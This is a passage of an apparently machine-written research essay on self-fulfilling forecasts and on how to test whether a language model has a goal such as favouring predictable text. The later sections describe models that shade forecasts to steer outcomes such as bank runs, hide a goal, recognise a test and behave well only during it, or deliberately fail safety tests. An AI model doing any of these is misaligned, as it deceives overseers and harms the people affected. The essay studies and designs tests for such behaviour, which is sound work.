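When an event has several fixed points, the score also favours some of them over others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that announces the probability p of a run on a bank. Depositors read the forecast, and the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table splits the expected squared error into its two parts for these and two other announcements.

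| Announced probability | Actual probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

Suppose the AI forecasts for a long series of similar banks, observes how often runs occur, and announces that rate as its next forecast. Starting from 0.5, it would announce 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually settle at 0.1. Starting anywhere above 0.6, it would settle at 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable because f has a slope of 1.225 there, so each update moves a nearby forecast about 22% further away.

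This learner settles at one of the two points where honest forecasts have the lowest error, but it isn't aiming for predictability. If the lower fixed point were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a learner that starts at 0.4 would settle at 0.3, with an expected error of 0.21, even though honest forecasts at 0.9 would have an error of only 0.09.

A score-maximiser that compares every possible announcement would announce that a run is certain. That announcement causes a run 94.6% of the time, so its expected error is 0.054, lower than the 0.09 at either stable fixed point. The bank would probably have survived if the forecast had been an honest 0.1.

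A score-maximiser that only makes small improvements can get stuck. The expected error peaks at an announcement of about 0.52, so a forecaster that starts below the peak ends up announcing about 0.031. This understates the danger, since the actual probability is then 0.082.

| Starting announcement | Updates to the observed rate | Improves its score in small steps | Compares every announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
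| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter should therefore include some starting points between 0.52 and 0.6, where even a score-maximiser that takes small steps moves in the opposite direction from an honest learner.

The general result also holds under the logarithmic rule. This rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who announces certainty and is wrong, so the best announcement is about 0.973, which makes the actual probability 0.937. The expected surprisal is then about 0.36 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

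Settling on a predictable outcome is therefore not evidence of a goal. Reaching the same outcome from every starting point is better evidence, but only if there are several stable fixed points. With just one, a learner that tracks the observed rate may also reach it from any starting point. Shaded reports are informative even with a single fixed point.

### Distinguishing shading from overconfidence

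Many forecasters announce probabilities that are too extreme because they are overconfident, which could look like shading. The mathematics provides a way to distinguish the two. With squared error, a score-maximising report short of certainty satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)·(p − ½)

The size and direction of the expected error therefore depend on how the forecast affects the event. If announcing the forecast makes the event more likely, the forecast should be too extreme. If announcing it makes the event less likely, as when a flood warning leads people to reinforce the banks, the forecast should be too close to one half. If nobody reads the forecast, it should be accurate.

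The table applies this to an event with a fixed point at 70%. The overconfident forecaster always adds 5 percentage points to its estimate.

| Effect of announcing 1 point more | Score-maximiser announces | Actual probability | Overconfident forecaster announces | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points higher | 76.7% | 71.3% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| None | 70.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
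| 0.2 points lower | 67.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 69.2% |

In the first row the two forecasters are almost impossible to tell apart. In the last row they err in opposite directions.

A forecaster could also pursue a predictability goal without shading its reports, by announcing only fixed points but always choosing the one that makes events easiest to predict. To test for this, an experimenter could use one set of questions with stable fixed points at 0.3 and 0.9, and another with stable fixed points at 0.1 and 0.7. A forecaster with the goal should choose 0.9 in the first set and 0.1 in the second, while one that favours high probabilities would choose 0.9 and 0.7.

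No published experiments seem to test language-model forecasters in this way, although they would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could show the model earlier announcements with the rates that followed, and ask for a forecast that will be accurate after people have read it. The prompt should not mention a score, because a model that adjusts its forecast after being asked for the best score is only following instructions. The experimenter could also ask what would happen after a particular announcement, to check that the model understands how announcements affect the rates.

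Even then, shading might be a habit left over from training on a score that included the forecaster's influence. The experimenter could reverse the influence described in the prompt, without further training, and see whether the shading reverses too. If it does, the shading is not a fixed habit, and the model must be using information about the influence, which is closer to having a goal.

### Changing the score

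One remedy is to choose a scoring rule that discourages shading. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for an event that either happens or doesn't, the error of a score-maximising report can be as small as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence on the event has a known limit. Their rules use exponential functions. In a simplified version, the error is f′(p)/K, where f′(p) is the strength of the influence and K is a number the designer chooses. If the influence is at most 0.2, K = 20 limits the error to 1 percentage point.

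But the penalty for a small misreport then varies greatly with p. It is proportional to exp(Kp), so with K = 20 it is about 28 times larger near 2/3 than near 1/2, and about 9 million times larger near 0.9 than near 0.1. A model trained on this score would have little incentive to be accurate about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalty varies enormously under every rule that guarantees a small error. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence.

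These rules still favour some fixed points over others. The version above rewards high announcements, so in the bank-run example a score-maximiser would choose a forecast near 0.9 over one near 0.1. It would cause bank runs even though its forecasts were almost perfectly honest. A designer who knew which outcome was bad could reverse the rule, but would then be using the forecaster to steer events.

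### Training for stable forecasts

Another approach is to change what training optimises. A forecast p* is performatively stable if it gets the best score when we hold the actual probability at f(p*):

p* ∈ argmax over p of S(p, f(p*))

Here S is the expected score. With a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

A small change in the training calculation determines whether a learner heads for a stable forecast or a score-maximising one. If training treats the actual probability as fixed, the slope of the squared error is 2(p − f(p)), which is zero at every fixed point. If training also takes the influence into account, the slope is

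2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)·(1 − 2p)

In the bank-run example at p = 0.9, the first term is zero and the second is about −0.51, so a higher announcement would lower the error. Without the second term, there is no incentive to shade the forecast. Ordinary gradient descent on observed outcomes omits that term, but selecting learners by overall score can restore the incentive, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

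Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradient training of this kind converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough there. They get a similar result in their model of prediction markets, where traders bet on events. When each trader has little weight, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point, because no one gains much by moving it.

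Stability does not determine which fixed point the forecaster reaches. The bank forecaster could settle at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider this safer than optimising the choice of fixed point, because the forecasts are honest and the forecaster isn't selecting an outcome to serve a goal such as low entropy. But a stable forecast can still be harmful, and readers can't tell from its accuracy that a better one was available.

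Language models that learn from data they have influenced raise the same issue. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory of stable points to language-model systems whose updates change their future training data. Such a system might settle into a predictable pattern simply because its training is stable there.

### Forecasting a world where nobody reads the answer

A more direct solution is to ask for forecasts about a world where nobody reads the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues say that earlier work on "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, mainly relied on asking about worlds that the forecaster can't influence. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke wrote about such systems in *Good and safe uses of AI oracles* (2017).

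When forecasts can change what they forecast, a developer could train the forecaster by having software withhold some of its answers at random and scoring only the withheld ones. A withheld answer has no effect on events, so a proper scoring rule again rewards honesty.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it answers the wrong question, because that condition no longer holds once someone reads it. Suppose a town has an 80% chance of a serious flood if nobody acts, and a 20% chance if the council reads a warning and builds a barrier. The 80% forecast is correct for the case where nobody reads it, and it is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show the council how much danger will remain after the barrier is built.

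The council could instead ask what will happen if it builds the barrier. This helps if it acts at once. Otherwise, the answer may depend on why it would build, and the reason might be another forecast. Two systems that each ignore their own influence but take account of the other's published forecasts can still move together towards a fixed point. To prevent this, the question would have to specify that people ignore every such system, which makes the imagined world even less like the real one.

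### Announcing a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events, and proposes to remove the forecaster's choice between fixed points. He worries that a capable system could use this choice to serve a hidden goal, and his example is a preference for worlds that are easier to predict.

In his main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. Heitzig would have the oracle announce a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

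C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here f(C′) is the probability of success if readers adopt some part C′ of the set and act on it. Every part that readers might adopt must lead to a probability in the set, and every probability in the set must result from some part. There may be several such sets, but one is always contained in all the others. The oracle must announce that one, so the rule fully determines what the oracle announces.

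The answer is simplest if the oracle has to announce an interval. We start with the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. We then calculate what the probability would be if readers were told that number, what it would be if they were told the result, and so on until the numbers settle. Under mild conditions, the oracle announces the interval between the first number and the last. In the bank-run example, if the probability of a run is 20% without a forecast, the next numbers are 15.8% and 12.9%, and they eventually settle at 10%. The oracle would announce "between 10% and 20%". If the probability without a forecast were 70%, it would announce "between 70% and 90%".

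This works if readers' response to a range lies between their responses to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig also works through a version of the startup example in which uncertainty unsettles people and pulls the outcome towards 0.4. If the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated points up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated reactions starting from 0.4 never reach them. Heitzig offers an alternative rule that includes every fixed point, but its answer of 10% to 90% wouldn't help the founder much.

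Someone still has to choose between these two rules, but can do so openly and in advance. Estimating f is harder because it requires predicting how people would react to many answers that the oracle never announces. Only the announced answer is followed by an outcome, so training can't directly correct mistakes about the others. If the system that estimates these reactions preferred predictable worlds, it could bias its estimates for unannounced answers and so change the set that the rule selects.

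## When a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism

Even if a language model passed every test described so far, we could still call it a mechanism, because its probabilities come from a fixed calculation on the text it receives. So we need a reason to say it also has a goal.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this strategy the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his description of it as interpreting a thing's behaviour "by treating it as if it were a rational agent". In the physical stance, we instead predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

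The physical stance works better for a falling stone because Newton's laws directly predict that it will follow a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would leave that path unexplained. For the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the intentional stance works better. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of its networks plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

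Dennett accepted that the stance applies even to thermostats, though this can seem absurd. Orseau and colleagues report that he regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the stance. They explain that it is a borderline case because describing its goal is about as simple as describing its mechanism. "Keep the room near 20 degrees" predicts little that "if the room is below 20 degrees, heat it" does not, so we can say that a thermostat has a goal, but we gain almost nothing by it.

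*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that simple systems such as thermostats are worth studying even if, as some writers still insist, they only behave as if they were agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and holds that we can usually interpret one system as an agent in many different ways. It therefore questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. If that is right, there may be no single answer to whether a model has a goal, but we can still ask whether a given goal predicts its choices better than a given mechanism does.

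### Goals as internal structure

Other people mean something stronger by "goal". A popular image in online debates about language models is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. The mask represents the helpful character that a chat model plays, and people argue about whether an agent with goals of its own is behind it.

Some of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. On a behavioural reading, a model has the goal of predicting the next word if its circuits predict it well. On a structural reading, the model must also maintain an internal representation of a target, compare that representation with its input, and act on the difference. Saying that a model has a goal in the structural sense is a claim about how the network works and how it will behave in new situations.

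A copying circuit does not meet the structural definition, because it doesn't compare anything with a target. But the definition does include thermostats, which act on the difference between a set temperature and the measured one. The definition is useful mainly because it gives researchers something to look for inside the network.

The behavioural reading also has a problem, which is that "predict the next word" describes everything a base model does, including imitating a helpful assistant or a villain. It therefore explains very little about any particular text. The claim that a model prefers easy text would be much more specific.

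### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows rules that link inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which tries to achieve something. Each description gives a probability to the observed behaviour. If the two descriptions are equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

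They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle chooses each move from its last move and what is in front of it. Under the agent explanation, it heads for a balloon but sometimes makes mistakes. The table shows the surprisal of the triangle's moves under each explanation, in nats, and a lower number means a better explanation.

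| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Running in circles is over 200 million times more probable under the device description. The indirect route still looks like an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach. The method can favour one description even when both fit poorly. For the random moves, it gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, but giving all four directions equal odds would have produced a surprisal of 138.6, which is lower than under either description.

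A language model stuck in a loop can be described as a device that copies the last sentence, or as an agent that chooses words to make the text that follows easy to predict. Once the loop is running, both descriptions predict the next word with near certainty, so another thousand repetitions hardly change the odds of one against the other.

A model that gives up likely words to make the later text easier to predict is more informative. With the tilt formula, the model chose word B, which leads to easier text, 64% of the time, while people chose it 40% of the time. Twenty such choices would typically favour the tilt over a temperature of 0.5 by about 120 to 1, but over a model that matches human writers by only about 11 to 1.

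A device could also have a separate habit for every pair of words, and some of these habits would favour the easier word by accident. The experimenter therefore has to keep testing new pairs. If the habits for earlier pairs don't predict the choice in a new one, the device description gives each word even odds. When all the pairs resemble A and B, the evidence for the tilt over the device description grows by only about 0.04 nats per pair, so it takes about 110 new pairs to reach odds of 100 to 1.

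### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. The method might count a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe, because it would be perfect for stopping the water. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

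Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75·0.9 + 0.25·0.1 = 0.7

If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, this falls to 0.3. A mouse that has learned about the change should now try to go left.

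Two further interventions show what the mouse's goal is. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should stop responding to where the cheese usually is; a system that keeps responding is following a cue rather than pursuing a consequence.

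A thermostat fails this test because it won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. One example is the learner that predicted 0.51 to remove later noise, which would have needed further training to find a new strategy.

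Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a recommender scored on predicted clicks instead of real ones. If its developers built the click predictor from past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictor, and through it the recommender. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the recommender would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the scoring was meant to prevent this.

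A language model can learn new consequences from examples in its text, without further training. An experimenter could therefore give it examples in which each repetition of a looping sentence leads to random words. A model with a copying bias would continue the loop, while one with a goal of predictable text should end it. But if the examples repeat the sentence less often, an accurate predictor will also assign repetition a lower probability, even without that goal. The examples must therefore change what follows each option, repeating the sentence or moving on, without changing how often each option appears.

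### A score for goal-directedness

Instead of classifying systems as agents or non-agents, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system with policy π and a possible goal U, it is

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π[Σ (log π*(d | s) − log 1/n)]

Here d is a decision, s is what the system can see when making it, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all decisions. The policies π* are the most random ones possible at each level of success in achieving U, so they build in no assumptions about the system except how well it achieves U. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's decisions than a random guess does.

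Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best π* also goes towards it 80% of the time, and gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50. A random guess gives them −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

We can apply this score to words A and B by treating later text that is easier to predict as the goal. As defined, the score is equally high for a policy that pursues a goal and one that avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which is negative when the system does worse than random choice. The last column uses a further adaptation, which replaces random choice with the probabilities of human writers.

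| | Chooses easier word B | MEG | Signed MEG | Signed, relative to human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 40% | 0.020 | −0.020 | 0 |
| Tilted model | 64% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.121 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 0.076 | −0.076 | −0.018 |

The low-temperature model gets the highest unsigned score, even though its choices make the later text harder to predict. The accurate model scores zero only in the last column, so a measure of a predictability goal must include both the sign and an estimate of what people would write.

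Looping is even more misleading. If the next word of the loop leads to the most predictable text, a model that almost always chooses it could score nearly 11 nats per word, the maximum for a vocabulary of 50,000. A copying bias is enough to produce that score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output text would not be very insightful, because some goal always fits a deterministic system's actions perfectly.

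They also prove that the score is zero for any goal the system cannot affect, so under teacher forcing a model's score for making the document predictable must be zero. In addition, they found that an optimal agent's score fell as its goal became easier to reach. Similarly, if nearly every continuation of a licence agreement is boilerplate, writing boilerplate is little evidence that a model has a goal.

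They also prove that a means can look like an end. Suppose a word affects the quality of an answer only by making the later text more predictable. A model that aims for quality will then appear at least as goal-directed towards predictability as towards quality. The experimenter has to break this connection, for example by scoring only the heading and not the page below it.

### Abilities that a model does not use

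A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, so weak performance does not show that it has no goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this with the ratio

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower and a model that could build a 19 cm tower builds an 18 cm one, the ratio is 0.75.

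Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five blocks, such as building the tallest possible two-block tower. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately and simulated the combined result.

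Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Everitt and colleagues also tried counting measurements as a sign of persistence, and found that weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block over and over. They point out that the count cannot separate habitual from deliberate behaviour, so they reported medians, because a few endless loops affect a median less than a mean.

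The ratio measures only goals given in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, but we can adapt it to a goal that nobody gave the model. Suppose human choices lead to text with 2.2 nats of entropy, while a model's ordinary choices lead to 1.7 nats, and its choices when asked to make the text easy to predict lead to 1.2. Without being asked, the model goes halfway from the human level to the lowest entropy it reaches when asked. If it can't lower the entropy even when asked, we can infer little about its preferences from its ordinary choices.

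### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both what GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did and what its internal state contained. They asked it to reach a goal square in grids that varied in size and number of walls. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to depend on habits such as favouring one direction.

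In grids with a key and a locked door blocking the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. In another grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An association between keys and success seems a simpler explanation than a desire for keys, though an observer who saw only these runs might infer such a desire. The association resembles a copying bias that continues after copying has stopped being useful.

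In a poster on the same study, Arghal and colleagues report using probes to recover a rough map of the grid from the model's internal state. Many moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on the recovered map, which suggests that the model was heading for the goal but misjudged where things were. The maps explained still more moves when the researchers considered several likely positions for the model and the goal. However, with enough candidate positions, almost any move will be correct for some pair, so that result needs a comparison with randomly chosen positions.

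The probes also predicted the next several moves better than random guessing among four directions. That is a low standard, since a model that usually keeps going the same way would also be easy to predict. As with the rhyme probes, neither result shows that the model used the information the probes recovered.

### A full test for a language model

No one seems to have published a full test for a predictability goal in a language model. Everitt et al. and Arghal et al. gave their models a goal to pursue, and the InstructGPT experiment with neutral labels was about offensive text. But the parts of such a test exist, and an experimenter could combine them as follows.

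The model reads a long text of short rounds. Each round opens with one of two invented words, "dovan" or "pelk", followed by 20 numbers from 1 to 64. The numbers are either random or consecutive from a random start, with 1 following 64. Each random number has a surprisal of 6 bits, so a random list totals 120 bits. In a consecutive list, the first number has a surprisal of 6 bits and each of the others perhaps 0.1 bits, so the list totals about 8 bits.

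A lottery picks the opening words, with "pelk" in 30% of rounds, and the introduction to the text explains this. An honest forecast for the next opening word is therefore 30% for "pelk", whatever numbers follow. The text comes in four versions:

| Version | After "dovan" (70% of rounds) | After "pelk" (30% of rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Random | Consecutive |
| Control for the link | Consecutive 30% of the time | Consecutive 30% of the time |
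| Reversed link | Consecutive | Random |
| Control for the reversed link | Consecutive 70% of the time | Consecutive 70% of the time |

In the controls, the opening word doesn't affect how easy the numbers are to predict, but each control contains as many easy lists as the version it is paired with. The opening words come in the same order in all four versions, so a copying bias could draw on the same sequence in each. The experimenter should also compare only points in the text that follow the same opening word and the same type of list.

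The next table shows the probability that each of four models assigns to "pelk". The habit and the predictability goal each double the odds of the word they favour.

| Model | Link | Reversed link | Either control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Habit of choosing "pelk" | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Predictability goal | 46% | 18% | 30% |

The experimenter can measure how much the preference worsens the model's predictions by scoring the model on more rounds from the lottery. Raising the probability of "pelk" from 30% to 46% adds about 0.08 bits of surprisal per round. If the model were choosing the opening words itself, the same change would reduce surprisal on the numbers by about 18 bits per round. With lists of only ten numbers, that reduction is about half as large. Under the tilt formula, the preference should then multiply the odds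 of "pelk" by about 1.4 instead of 2, whereas a habit should still double them.

Because the later gain is so large, the test can detect a very weak preference. A tilt of β = 0.009 doubles the odds, whereas the example with words A and B used β = 0.5. An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities can measure the effect precisely from each text. One who can only sample words needs about 70 samples per version to distinguish 46% from 30% at two standard errors, and about 4,300 to distinguish 32% from 30%.

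The experimenter should also reverse the link partway through some texts. After enough new examples, a model with the goal should switch from "pelk" to "dovan". Asking it which word now leads to consecutive numbers would show whether it had noticed the change. In another version, the software could forbid the favoured word and introduce a third that also leads to easy lists.

A model cannot infer from the rounds alone whether anyone will use its next word. Some texts should continue with the word the model chooses, and their introduction should explain this. These texts have no lottery to fix the honest forecast, so they need controls with the same introduction. They should also begin with different runs of opening words, since a learner without a goal can settle into different behaviour depending on how the text starts. Context swapping could then show whether the model favours text that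 is easy for it to predict, or easy for any copy of it.

Before testing an ordinary model, the experimenter should check that the whole test can tell a model deliberately tilted toward predictable text from one sampled at a low temperature.

### Where the test could go wrong

The estimate of the honest forecast may be wrong, because a model might misjudge the true frequency set by the lottery after seeing a limited number of examples. If it gave "pelk" 35% in every version, comparing that with the true 30% would wrongly suggest a slight preference. Comparing the versions with each other avoids this error. Ordinary prose has no lottery, so the experimenter needs continuations written by people. A second language model is a poor substitute because it may have learned the same errors from similar training documents.

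The link between the words and the numbers could also change the honest forecast. People often like tidy lists, and someone who noticed that "pelk" leads to one might use it more. A model that did not fully rely on the description of the lottery could therefore accurately predict more uses of "pelk" in the linked version. It would then be imitating a person who likes tidy lists, and neither control would reveal this.

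An experimenter could separate imitation from a goal by varying who appears to be writing. Half the texts might appear to come from a clerk who loves order, and half from one who hates it. Suppose that imitation multiplies the odds of the easy word by 3 for the first clerk and divides them by 3 for the second, while the model's own goal doubles them in both cases. The odds would then change by factors of 6 and 2/3. The square root of their product is 2, which is the model's own contribution. This method works only if the two clerks' effects are equally strong, and it is harder to apply to a chat model, which may keep some of its usual character in every role.

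A capable system might also hide its goal. Arghal and colleagues note that a system whose goal differs from the intended one could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves its goal. A model that recognised the test could give honest forecasts during it and favour predictable text elsewhere. The experimenter could vary how obvious the test is and see whether the preference shrinks as the test becomes easier to recognise. But if the model recognises every version, its behaviour in the test can't rule out a hidden goal.

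Internal evidence would help with this, but it has limits. A model that hides a preference for easy text must still work out which word leads to it, but an honest model must work out the same thing to predict the numbers. Finding this information inside the network therefore wouldn't reveal a goal unless the researchers also showed that it affects which word the model chooses.
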